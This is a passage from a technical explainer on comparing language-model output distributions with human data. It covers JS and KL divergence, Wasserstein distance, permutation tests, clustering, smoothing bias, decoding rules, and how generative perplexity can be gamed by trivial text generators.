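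Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the lowest average JS of the four general models, 0.45. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to caution, since Qwen overused the label "neutral" by 16 percentage points and so avoided large errors. GPT-5.4-mini overused "disapproval" by 18 points and underused "neutral" by 12. All four models' uncertainty tracked the annotators' uncertainty about equally poorly. A shop trying to find angry customers would want to know that Qwen overuses "neutral", and only the signed differences for each category show this. Inoshita and colleagues recommend publishing these differences next to any overall score.

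### How large is a large divergence?

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to this whole way of judging models. They argue that choosing among the many measures of difference between two distributions is arbitrary unless researchers say which properties they need. For example, reversing the order of a KL divergence could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people. Deciding which values count as large is also subjective, and a baseline doesn't solve this because the choice of baseline is subjective too.

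They propose testing instead whether the model's answers and the people's could have come from the same distribution. For a given question, they pool all the answers, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes and compute how much the groups differ. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, they reject the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. They measure the difference with a chi-squared statistic, which compares the count of each answer with the count expected if both groups had the same distribution. As a check, they also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative proportions.

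In one application of the method, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, answered 498 contentious survey questions in the role of different groups of Americans. For every group, the chi-squared test rejected equality on at least 75% of the questions. Rejections were more common on questions that divided the public.

The chi-squared test detects whether there is any difference, but doesn't measure how large it is. With n answers from each side and two similar distributions, the chi-squared statistic is close to 4n times the JS divergence in nats, so the test is roughly a threshold on JS that becomes stricter as the sample grows. If a simulator never writes invoice requests, for example, this adds about 1 to the statistic with 100 messages from each side and about 100 with 10,000. The cut-off for four categories is 7.8 in both cases, so the same simulator would usually pass with 100 messages and always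 fail with 10,000. In a large enough sample, even a trivial excess of parcel questions would make it fail.

The method still requires someone to make arbitrary choices about the statistic and the 95% level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also needs the answers to have an order, although Hong and colleagues criticise Wasserstein distance for assuming that answers lie at meaningful distances from one another. The test is good at ruling out sampling noise, which a JS score alone can't do. The two work better together, because the test shows whether there is a difference to explain and the JS score, compared with a human baseline, shows how large it is. The shuffling method works with any statistic, so the shop could use JS both to test for a difference and to measure its size.

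### When the answers have an order

JS treats every category as equally different from every other. That is reasonable for the shop's types of request, but many survey answers run along a scale. Suppose a survey offers four answers, and two models each move 30 percentage points away from "strongly agree":

| Answer | People | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
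| Agree | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Disagree | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Model X softens some people's agreement, and model Y reverses it. Both have a JS divergence of 0.081 nats from the people's answers, because they produce the same pairs of human and model shares and the formula doesn't depend on which answer each pair belongs to. The two models also have the same forward KL and the same backward KL.

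Wasserstein distance can. Imagine each distribution as piles of earth on the four answers. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. For answers in order, it has a simple formula:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

F_P(k) is the share of people who gave one of the first k answers, F_Q(k) is the same share for the model, and the sum runs over every k except the last. For the people, the running totals are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For model X they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, so the distance is 0.3. For model Y they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.9. Dividing by the largest possible value, which is one less than the number of answers, gives 0.1 for model X and 0.3 for model Y.

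Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, chose Wasserstein distance over KL and JS for this reason. They had three models play people of a given country, sex, age and education and rate how important God is in their lives from one to ten, then compared the answers with the World Values Survey. In the survey, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education answered ten. When Bielik-11B, a Polish model, played such a man, it answered five 90% of the time, and the normalised Wasserstein distance was 0.365. The order of the answers carries much of the information on a ten-point scale, and JS would treat a model that answered nine instead of ten exactly like one that answered one.

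Wasserstein distance can give the same score to a model whose answer nobody chose and a model whose answer half the population chose. Suppose half of a population answers one and half answers ten. A model that always answers five and a model that always answers ten both have a normalised distance of 0.5, but their JS divergences are 1 bit and 0.31 bits. Li and Farnia prove a related result for fitting in two or more dimensions, where the one-peaked model with the lowest Wasserstein distance can end up far from every mode of the data. A model that always gives a middle answer can therefore look acceptable under Wasserstein distance on a question that splits the public, so it's worth computing JS as well.

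Wasserstein distance also requires the answers to have an order. Merzlyakova and colleagues studied 158 gender-related questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions that researchers often score with this distance. Only about 40% of the answer sets in the collection are clearly ordered. The others are weakly ordered or unordered, and "refused", an option on every question, has no natural place on a scale. Assigning positions to such answers makes the distance depend on an invented order.

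They therefore reported the Wasserstein distance, the JS distance and the average of the two. But weighting the two measures equally doesn't give them equal influence. When the models answered in their own words and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options, the JS distance supplied about two-thirds of the combined score. Where a survey mixes ordered and unordered questions, it is clearer to use Wasserstein distance for the ordered ones and JS distance for the rest, and to average each group separately.

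## How are the divergences estimated when only samples are available?

The shop's tables list the real share of every type of request, but in practice the shop has only a sample of real messages and whatever a model writes. Each log-ratio in a KL divergence needs both P(x), the probability that a real customer would write exactly the message x, and Q(x), the probability that the model would. For many models the shop can compute Q(x) by multiplying the probabilities of the message's successive tokens, but nobody knows P(x).

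### Ranking models without knowing P

We can split the forward KL into two averages over real data:

KL(P‖Q) = (average of ln P(x)) − (average of ln Q(x))

The first average is minus the entropy of P. It is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so it cancels when the shop compares two of them:

KL(P‖A) − KL(P‖B) = average over real data of [ln B(x) − ln A(x)]

A real parcel question scores ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, which favours model A, and a real damaged-goods message scores ln(0.15/0.01) = 2.71, which favours model B. The average over all real messages is 0.216, the gap between model A's forward KL of 0.397 and model B's of 0.181. The shop can estimate this gap by averaging the scores of a sample of real messages.

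*Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2026) uses this cancellation to build confidence intervals. The estimate is an average of independent scores, so for large samples its error roughly follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is that of the scores divided by √n. The shop's scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. With 100 real messages, the 95% interval would typically run from about −0.03 to 0.46, so the shop couldn't be sure that model B is better. With 1,000 messages, it would run from about 0.14 to 0.29.

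They also prove that, among divergences that average a smooth function of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over the model's outputs, only forward KL and its multiples have this property. With backward KL, the difference between two models still contains the sum of [B(x) − A(x)]·ln P(x), which is zero only if ln P(x) has the same average over both models' outputs. With JS, P(x) is inside the logarithm of the mixture and can't be separated from the model's probability.

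Gao and colleagues tested the intervals by drawing 1,000 points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution and comparing two models whose true scores they knew, repeating this 1,000 times. Their 90% intervals contained the true difference close to 90% of the time. Estimating each forward KL separately and subtracting gave unreliable intervals because the separate estimates were heavily biased. Two kernel-based methods, which compare samples using a chosen measure of similarity, gave valid intervals but detected real differences less often.

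On CIFAR-10 photographs, a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, did better with 100 steps than with 50 by 16.6 to 17.4 nats per image, while a kernel-based score did not distinguish the two versions. On Wikipedia text, the largest GPT-2 model beat the smallest by 68 to 72 nats per paragraph. (The paper prints these gaps with the opposite sign to its own formula, but the models' perplexities confirm the order.) Storing the largest model's numbers in 16 bits each made no detectable difference (interval −0.002 to 0.008).

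A clearly lower forward KL does not guarantee better samples. If 99% of the 100-step model's samples were replaced with noise, its forward KL would rise by at most 4.6 nats per image, by the earlier argument, and would still be about 12 nats lower than the 50-step model's.

The method also requires accurate values of Q(x). When Gao and colleagues added random errors of about 1% to the numbers from which they computed one model's probabilities, their 90% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, but with 5% errors this fell to 46%. Companies that sell access to a model may not reveal its probabilities. Engineers also often block unlikely tokens when they generate text, which makes the forward KL infinite if any real text contains a blocked token. The comparison then has to use the probabilities from before blocking, so it ranks the underlying models rather than the text that users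 see.

The cancellation gives the gap between two models but not the distance of either from the data, and it doesn't show which types of request a model misses. Even if the shop can compute the probability a model gives each message, the probability of the damaged-goods type is a sum over every possible message about damaged goods. The shop has to estimate that sum by generating messages from the model and counting how many are about damaged goods.

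### Finding a substitute for P

Backward KL is the average of ln Q(x) − ln P(x) over the model's outputs. The shop can generate as many outputs as it likes, but it needs ln P(x) for each one. One substitute for P is another language model, R, which gives KL(Q‖R). This differs from the backward KL by the average of ln(P(x)/R(x)) over Q's outputs. If Q and R both learned to overproduce the same phrases from the same web pages, this difference would hide the spurious mode.

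Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* that the model under evaluation may be the best available estimate of P, but using it as the substitute for P would always give a divergence of zero. They instead trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four, because such simple models should make different mistakes from neural networks. They also warn that evaluation sets usually contain only one to ten thousand sentences, too few to train a good substitute.

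Meister and colleagues used GPT-J, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the smaller models they tested, as a substitute for the true distribution. They also tried the test text itself, putting all the probability on the token that actually came next. As they blocked more of the unlikely tokens, the total variation distance generally rose with GPT-J as the reference and fell with the test text. Whether blocking appeared to help or harm the models therefore depended on the reference.

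Some models can generate samples but don't provide Q(x). Researchers used to estimate it with Parzen windows, which place a small bell curve around each of perhaps 10,000 samples and average the curves. Theis and colleagues showed on images of handwritten digits that this can fail badly. Samples of real images gave an estimated log-likelihood of 243 nats, while samples from a crude model that only repeated 10,000 averaged training images gave 313, although that model's true log-likelihood is minus infinity.

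A classifier can estimate the ratio P(x)/Q(x) directly. If it is trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples and gives x a probability D(x) of being real, then ln[D(x)/(1 − D(x))] estimates the log-ratio. Averaging this over real samples estimates the forward KL, and averaging its negative over generated samples estimates the backward KL. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) similarly estimates density ratios using a model trained to match images and captions, and checks the error by repeating the estimate on resampled texts and images.

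Estimating KL from a classifier's log-ratios works poorly when the two sources are easy to tell apart. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.999999 both mean "almost certainly real", but their log-ratios are 6.9 and 13.8, so the KL estimate depends on how confident the classifier is. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to separate real from simulated users, and its accuracy ranged from 91% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator. Accuracy that high is good evidence of a large gap, but the classifier's log-ratios would give an unreliable KL estimate.

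Nearest-neighbour estimators need no classifier. They estimate each sample's density around a point from the distance to its closest neighbours. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found them reliable on simple synthetic images with 6 to 15 dimensions, but they increasingly underestimated the divergence in higher dimensions. According to a result that Gao and colleagues cite, the error of even the best KL estimator shrinks roughly as n to the power −2/d, for n samples in d dimensions. Ten times as much data therefore removes about 37% of the error in ten dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,000 dimensions, which is typical of the numerical representations of text that researchers compare.

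### Grouping outputs into clusters

Estimating probabilities by counting is much easier with a few hundred categories than with endless possible texts. Pimentel and colleagues took 5,000 texts by people and 5,000 by a model, and used GPT-2 XL to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. They compressed the embeddings while keeping 90% of their variance, then used k-means to sort all 10,000 into 500 clusters of nearby points. The share of each source's texts in each cluster gives two lists of probabilities, from which one can calculate any divergence without knowing the probability of any individual text. MAUVE uses this method, as do Mehri and colleagues.

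The cluster divergence leaves something out:

KL between texts = KL between clusters + average KL within clusters

The average on the right is over real data and is never negative, so the cluster KL is always a lower bound on the KL between texts. In the study of simulated users, clustering lost much of the divergence. The classifier was right at least 91% of the time, which implies a JS divergence of at least 0.39 nats between the embeddings of real and simulated users, but the smallest cluster JS that Mehri and colleagues report for any single simulator is 0.246.

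Pimentel and colleagues found that the lower bound from clustering is not a good approximation to the divergence between texts. The cluster probabilities of generated texts correlated negatively with the true probabilities under the model that wrote them, while the probabilities from 5-gram models agreed strongly with the true ones.

One study calculated five divergences for eight text generators (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two ways of sampling), using both 5-gram models and clusters. Every divergence correlated more strongly with human ratings when it was calculated from clusters. Backward KL and JS did slightly better than MAUVE's own measure, so the study attributes MAUVE's success mainly to its clusters. The test was small, with eight systems from one family of models, and all the text was English.

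They then altered human-written texts to test which features of the text affect the clusters. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the scores, and all the cluster divergences were still lower for these texts than for GPT-2 XL's output. Cutting texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words, or joining the first half of one text to the second half of another, also raised the divergences noticeably. The clusters therefore seem to reflect coherence more than basic grammar. This may suit the evaluation of models that already write grammatically, but anyone who knew about it could exploit it to get a better score.

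Clusters also depend on the texts used to form them. When Pimentel and colleagues formed clusters from general web pages, a text's cluster indicated whether it was positive or negative, but not its topic or author. Clusters formed from texts that differed in topic indicated the topic. The shop should therefore cluster its own customers' messages and check that damaged goods and returns fall into different clusters.

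The estimates also depend on what the embedding describes. When Mehri and colleagues embedded raw conversations, every simulator looked close to real users. They had given each simulator a goal taken from a real conversation, so the topics matched by design. The gaps were much larger when they embedded a language model's descriptions of how each user behaved.

### Empty clusters

A KL divergence can be infinite when a cluster is empty or when nobody chose a survey answer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares language models' answers with those of American survey respondents and uses JS divergence partly for this reason.

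Researchers usually smooth the shares before computing KL so that none is zero, and the amount of smoothing can determine the score. Suppose a model never produces a mode that makes up 10% of the real data. If the analyst replaces the model's zero with one in a million, the mode adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.15 nats to the forward KL. If the analyst uses one in a thousand instead, the mode adds 0.46 nats. JS divergence needs no smoothing, and the mode adds 0.035 nats to it.

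Smoothing also changes the shares of clusters that are not empty. Adding α to each of k probabilities and rescaling so that they sum to one gives

(p + α)/(1 + kα) = (1 − w)·p + w·(1/k), where w = kα/(1 + kα).

Adding α to the probability of each of the k clusters and renormalizing gives a mixture of the original distribution and a uniform one, which assigns every cluster the same probability. The weight of the uniform part is w, which equals one half when α = 1/k. Meister and colleagues add one in a million to each token's probability. Because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, the uniform part makes up nearly 5% of the result.

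Adding α to each count has a much smaller effect, because the counts sum to n and not to one. The weight of the uniform part is then kα/(n + kα). Here are three versions of smoothing for 500 clusters and 5,000 outputs from each source, where the model misses one cluster that holds 10% of the real data:

| Smoothing | Weight of uniform part | Model's share of the empty cluster | Cluster's forward KL term, nats |
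|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1/500 to each count | 0.02% | 0.0000004 | 1.24 |
| Add 1 to each count | 9% | 0.0002 | 0.57 |
| Add 1/500 to each probability | 50% | 0.001 | 0.20 |

Pimentel and colleagues use the middle version. Papers often call all three versions "Laplace smoothing", so a reader given only that name and a value of α can't interpret a score.

Mixing each distribution half and half with a uniform one cuts the KL divergence between them at least in half, because KL is convex. The KL between two mixtures is at most the average of the KLs between their parts, and the KL between the identical uniform parts is zero. When the distributions are close and the clusters are about the same size, the KL falls to about a quarter of its original value, because it depends on the squared differences and mixing halves each difference.

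It also brings the forward and backward KL closer together. These are the shop's scores in nats before and after adding ¼ to each of the four probabilities:

| | A, forward | A, backward | B, forward | B, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.429 |
| Half uniform | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.034 |

Before smoothing, one direction was more than twice the other for both models, which showed that model A misses a mode and model B has a spurious one. After smoothing, the directions differed by only about 15%. Mixing pulls every ratio between real and model shares towards 1, where the two directions are almost equal. Heavy smoothing can therefore hide whether a model misses a mode or has a spurious one.

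### Two samples of the same data also differ

Suppose a perfect simulator generates 5,000 messages and the shop compares them with 5,000 real ones. The shares will differ slightly by chance, and since a divergence can't be negative, these differences push the score above zero. We can use the formula JS = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) to calculate how far above zero.

A sample usually looks less varied than its source. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard result that the entropy of a sample of size n over k categories is too low by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats. The two samples contribute this error with a minus sign, so together they raise the JS divergence by (k − 1)/(2n). The mixture pools 2n outputs, so its entropy is too low by only (k − 1)/(4n). The expected JS divergence between two samples from the same source is therefore

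(k − 1)/(2n) − (k − 1)/(4n) = (k − 1)/(4n).

With k = 500 clusters and n = 5,000 outputs from each source, the bias in the JS estimate is 499/20,000, or 0.025 nats. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias for JS and a wider family of divergences from the entropies in the same way. The chi-squared statistic is close to 4n times the JS divergence when the distributions are similar, a link that *Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence for simulator-based models with categorical output* (2022) develops. When the sources are identical, this statistic averages k − 1, which gives the same 0.025. The standard deviation of the JS score is then only about 0.0016, so the score is too high by nearly the same amount each time, and averaging repeated experiments would not correct it.

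The formula assumes that each cluster contains several outputs from each source. Estimating the divergence from word counts is harder, because larger samples keep adding new words. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that the bias is then proportional to the number of different words in the sample divided by the sample size n. Because the number of different words grows with n, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

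The simplest remedy is to measure a baseline by scoring one sample of real data against another. Mehri and colleagues matched each real conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal. The JS divergence was 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks, both close to the 0.025 expected from chance alone. A simulator that scored 0.03 would be almost as close to real users as other real users are.

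The baseline also helps show how they smoothed. They report Laplace smoothing with α = 1/k, but not whether they added it to counts or probabilities. Without smoothing, the KL between two samples of the same data would be about (k − 1)/n, or 0.1, four times the JS. Adding 1/500 to the counts would barely lower it. But their baseline KL on coding tasks is 0.025 in both directions, slightly below the JS. We would expect this if they added 1/500 to the probabilities, which mixes each distribution equally with a uniform one. That would also help explain why GPT-5.4 has nearly equal forward and backward scores.

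A baseline has to match the size of the real comparison. *GEMCo* (2026) tests a substitute for confidential counselling data by comparing 86 generated conversations with 124 real ones. For its baseline, it first splits the real conversations at random into halves of 62, a thousand times, and records the JS divergence between the halves each time. It splits whole conversations rather than the labelled passages within them because passages from the same conversation resemble each other, and putting some in each half would make the halves look too similar.

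But the divergence expected by chance is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ for sample sizes n₁ and n₂, so it is about 1.6 times as high for two halves of 62 as for samples of 86 and 124. Flawed generated data could then pass as real. *GEMCo* therefore adds another baseline, which draws groups of 86 and 124 from the real conversations with replacement. Every comparison between generated and real data scored above the 95th percentile of this baseline, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

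Subtracting the baseline from every model's score can overcorrect, because the bias comes from clusters that both samples share, and a model that has almost nothing in common with the data has almost no bias. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes a correction that adapts to each comparison. The analyst draws new samples from the observed shares, measures how much the JS divergence rises on average, and subtracts that rise. According to the paper, this is possible because JS is always finite, whereas a single empty category in a resample can make a KL infinite.

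### How many clusters?

Using more clusters can separate types of request that fewer clusters would merge, but it also adds noise. With 5,000 outputs from each source, the expected JS divergence for a perfect model is about 0.0025 with 50 clusters, 0.025 with 500 and 0.1 with 2,000. Scores computed with different numbers of clusters or samples are therefore not comparable.

Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, analyze this trade-off for a detector of machine-written text. The detector sorts tokens into k levels of surprise, counts how often each level follows each other level, and compares the pattern with those of human and machine writing. The error from merging different levels shrinks in proportion to 1/k, while the main part of the sampling error grows like k^1.5/√N for a reference text of N tokens. The two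 balance when k is proportional to N^(1/5), so doubling the number of levels requires 32 times as much text. The exponent is different for clusters of messages, because the detector estimates k² shares while clustering requires only k, but the number of clusters should likewise grow more slowly than the sample.

The number of clusters may matter less for ranking. Mehri and colleagues ranked their 24 simulators using 50 to 2,000 clusters, and for every measure, each ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 with the one from 500 clusters. However, this shows only that the order is stable, and a type of behaviour that every simulator misses would hardly affect that order.

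A few well-chosen categories can be much more sensitive to a particular missing type than hundreds of automatic ones. If a simulator never writes invoice requests, which make up 1% of the real data, the JS divergence rises by about 0.0035. With 500 clusters and 5,000 messages from each source, that increase is only about two standard deviations above a baseline of 0.025, so it is easy to miss. With the shop's four types, the baseline is 0.00015, and the same increase is more than 20 times the baseline.

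## Can the choice of measure reverse a verdict on a model?

Forward and backward KL rank the shop's invented models A and B in opposite orders. The same thing happens with real models. Leaving out an entropy term or changing the reference distribution can also reverse a ranking.

### Rules for choosing the next token

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, drawing one, and repeating. Even a good model leaves a little probability on thousands of unsuitable tokens. Meister and colleagues give the example of a model that puts one part in a thousand on such tokens at each step. A 200-token text then has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a single bad token can derail everything after it. Engineers therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing. Meister and colleagues studied five rules for doing this:

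- Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. A T below 1 favours the likely tokens.
- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.
- Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the average surprise at that point, up to a similar threshold.
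- Eta-sampling drops every token below a cut-off, which is lower when the model is less certain.

They applied each rule at many settings to two sizes of GPT-2 and to a small GPT-Neo model. At each position in WebText, a set of web pages, they compared the adjusted probabilities with their two references, GPT-J's probabilities and the token that came next. They used a floor of 10⁻⁶ where a score would otherwise be infinite.

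As the rules became stricter, forward cross-entropy generally got worse and backward cross-entropy got better. Meister and colleagues interpreted this as trading recall for precision. But backward KL, which is backward cross-entropy minus the model's entropy, got worse.

The shop's request types can show why, if we treat them as tokens. Suppose a model matches the real shares exactly and we apply top-k sampling with smaller and smaller k. These are the scores in nats, with the same floor of 10⁻⁶:

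| Types kept | Forward cross-entropy | Backward cross-entropy | Model's entropy | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.069 | 1.069 | 1.069 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.152 | 1.034 | 1.024 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 3.292 | 0.885 | 0.662 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 6.908 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The model started out perfect, so every cut makes it worse. Backward cross-entropy improves anyway, because the remaining types are the most common ones and so the least surprising. The model's entropy falls faster, so backward KL, which is backward cross-entropy minus entropy, rises. Forward and backward KL both show that stricter rules moved the models away from GPT-J, so the apparent conflict between the two directions comes from leaving out the entropy term.

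### The reference can matter more than the formula

Meister and colleagues found no clear explanation for why stricter rules lowered the total variation distance when the reference was the actual next token instead of GPT-J, but there is a simple one. When the reference puts all its probability on one token x, its total variation distance from the model is 1 − Q(x). The average distance therefore falls when the model puts more probability on the token that actually comes next, and it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token. In the shop example, the average distance from single real messages falls from 0.62 with all four types to 0.50 with only parcel questions, while the distance from the real shares rises from 0 to 0.50.

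With this reference and a floor of 10⁻⁶, backward cross-entropy is also a linear function of Q(x), so it ranks the settings in the same order as total variation. As expected, the two measures have identical correlations with text quality for all three models.

To measure quality, Meister and colleagues had the models generate 1,000 continuations of 35-token prompts for each setting and scored them with MAUVE, which compares clusters of generated and human text. These are the rank correlations between each measure and MAUVE. For a good measure, the correlation should be close to −1, since a low divergence should go with a high MAUVE score.

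| Measure | GPT-J as reference | Actual next token as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Backward KL | −0.73 to −0.80 | −0.25 to −0.50 |
| Total variation | −0.73 to −0.77 | −0.02 to −0.18 |
| Forward KL | −0.33 to −0.49 | −0.42 to −0.61 |
| Backward cross-entropy | −0.11 to 0.08 | −0.02 to −0.18 |

With GPT-J as the reference, backward KL tracks quality best and backward cross-entropy hardly tracks it. With the actual next token as the reference, forward KL tracks quality best for every model, so changing the reference reverses which direction of KL looks more trustworthy.

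MAUVE scores were highest at intermediate settings, not at those with the lowest backward cross-entropy, so truncation improved the score only up to a point. However, MAUVE is itself a divergence measure, and the study had no human raters.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are old and small, but later tests mostly show the same trade-off. *Decoding Decoded* (2024), which includes the newer Mistral v0.3 model, reports that nucleus sampling did well at the mild setting of 0.95. Beam search, which searches for highly probable texts instead of sampling, never scored above 25.27 on a MAUVE scale where human text scores 100. No decoding rule reached the human level on every metric.

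Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, tested the effect of sampling temperature on models including Llama 3.1 70B. Lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall on almost every task. Raising it improved recall little or not at all, and raising it further reduced recall, because few tokens are acceptable at any point in a text and a high temperature moves probability to the many that are not.

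They also tested nucleus sampling on story writing. Precision here is the share of generated stories that fall close to real ones, and recall is the share of real stories that fall close to generated ones:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.848 | 0.086 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 0.805 | 0.058 |
| Nucleus, 0.8 | 0.886 | 0.033 |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.001 |

At 0.5, nearly every story is realistic, but almost all the variety is lost. At 0.9, both scores fell, so a mild cut does not always improve precision.

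Verine and colleagues also propose training objectives that favour recall, and whether these improve a model again depends on the measure. One objective raised the recall of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from 8.9% to 12.6% with precision unchanged at about 81%. The model's MAUVE score fell slightly, from 0.104 to 0.096, so MAUVE alone would show no improvement.

### Generative perplexity

Diffusion language models start from noise or blanks and refine a whole text over many steps. Researchers usually can't compute the exact probability these models give a real text, so they can't measure forward KL. Many report generative perplexity instead. They generate texts with the model, compute the average surprise per token under another language model, called the scorer, and take the exponential. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) does this with GPT-2 Large as the scorer. A perplexity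 of 17 means that the average surprise per token equals that of a choice among 17 equally likely tokens, and lower is better.

Generative perplexity is the exponential of the backward cross-entropy per token, with the scorer in place of the real data. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, write it as

generative perplexity = exp(KL(Q‖R) + H(Q)),

where R is the scorer and both terms are per token. A model can lower it by getting closer to the scorer or by becoming less varied. If the KL stays the same and the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, perplexity falls by 26%.

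Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at several temperatures and found that small changes in temperature produced entirely different rankings. With 128 refinement steps, the models' entropies were never more than 0.4 nats apart, so nothing looked obviously wrong.

One proposal is to plot perplexity against entropy over a range of temperatures and compare models at matched points. This is better than comparing single numbers, but it doesn't always produce one winner. Duo was best when the models matched the entropy of real web text, and CANDI was best when they matched its perplexity.

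The method also needs an estimate of the entropy of whole texts. Pynadath and colleagues use unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within each text, and argue that it should rank models in the same order as whole-text entropy would. But they show only that it gives an upper limit on whole-text entropy, and a model with a high limit can still have low entropy.

### Beating trained models with nonsense

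Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, exploit this gap. They built four text generators that involve no training and produce incoherent text by design. One, called Periodic, repeats one varied list of tokens throughout every text. Another, called Mirror, draws tokens independently for the first half of a text and copies them into the second half. A scoring model soon assigns high probability to the repeated tokens.

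They compared these generators with trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using 1,024 texts from each source. Self-BLEU measures how much a source's texts overlap with one another:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
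| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary language model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |

Periodic writes only one text, yet it has the highest unigram entropy in the benchmark and a lower perplexity than every trained model except CoBit-M. Other versions of Periodic had perplexities of 4.73 to 7.14, far below that of real text, and unigram entropies in the same range as those of trained models.

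The choice of measure also changes the ranking of trained models. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the 12 models but came last on average across six measures that compare generated texts with real ones, where the ordinary language model came first. As CoBit-M used more refinement steps, its perplexity fell below that of real text, but its outputs became more alike and moved further from the data.

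Among the trained models alone, generative perplexity is a fair measure of fluency. Its rank correlation with the preferences of Nemotron, a large language model acting as a judge, was 0.90. The trouble is that fluency isn't closeness to the data, and for some models not even fluency follows from predictability. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, study models trained with a reward and a KL penalty. The best such model is the target G from the section on training, so for every text y,

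ln Q₀(y) + R(y)/β = ln G(y) + ln Z,

where Q₀ is the starting model, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. In a large sample from G, the average of ln G(y) is close to a constant, minus the entropy of G. Samples with a higher average reward must therefore have a lower average log-probability under the starting model. Tan and colleagues also found this trade-off in open models trained on human preferences. Anyone who used the starting model as the scorer would give the better-liked samples a worse perplexity.

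### Can the missing entropy be put back?

Subtracting the entropy of the generated texts would turn the score into a backward KL, but Franca and Tong explain why this fails in practice. With 1,024 texts that are all different, a simple estimate of the entropy is ln 1,024, or 6.93 nats, however many texts the model can write. They also tried dividing the perplexity by an estimate based on how varied the tokens are at each position across texts. This catches Periodic, but Mirror then scores better than any trained diffusion model.

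Even an exact backward KL would barely increase here if the model dropped modes. Omitting half of the real data gives a divergence of 0.693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token over 1,024 tokens, which would change a perplexity of 17.1 by about 0.01.

Franca and Tong's replacement is the Jeffreys coding divergence, which uses file compression to estimate both directions of KL. They fit one compressor to 512 real documents and another to 512 generated ones, then freeze both. The extra space new real documents take up under the generated-text compressor estimates the forward KL. The extra space new generated documents take up under the real-text compressor estimates the backward KL. The score is the average of the two, in bits per byte.

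Periodic scores 3.97, while the trained models score between 0.08 and 0.46. The compressor predicts each bit from at most the previous 20, about two and a half letters, so the score reflects spelling and common letter patterns but not whether a text makes sense. This may be why Mirror, at 0.479, is barely worse than CoBit-M, at 0.456. Franca and Tong therefore recommend using the score alongside judgements from a language model, two checks on variety, MAUVE and other comparisons with real text.

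### Image models with a known target

All of these studies had to use a substitute for the true distribution. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by drawing 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model that gives an exact probability for every image, and treating Image-GPT as the real distribution. They then trained PixelSnail and VD-VAE image models of several sizes on 70,000 of the images, saving a copy of each model every five passes through the data. Because they knew P(x), they could estimate both directions of KL and compare them with the usual image metrics.

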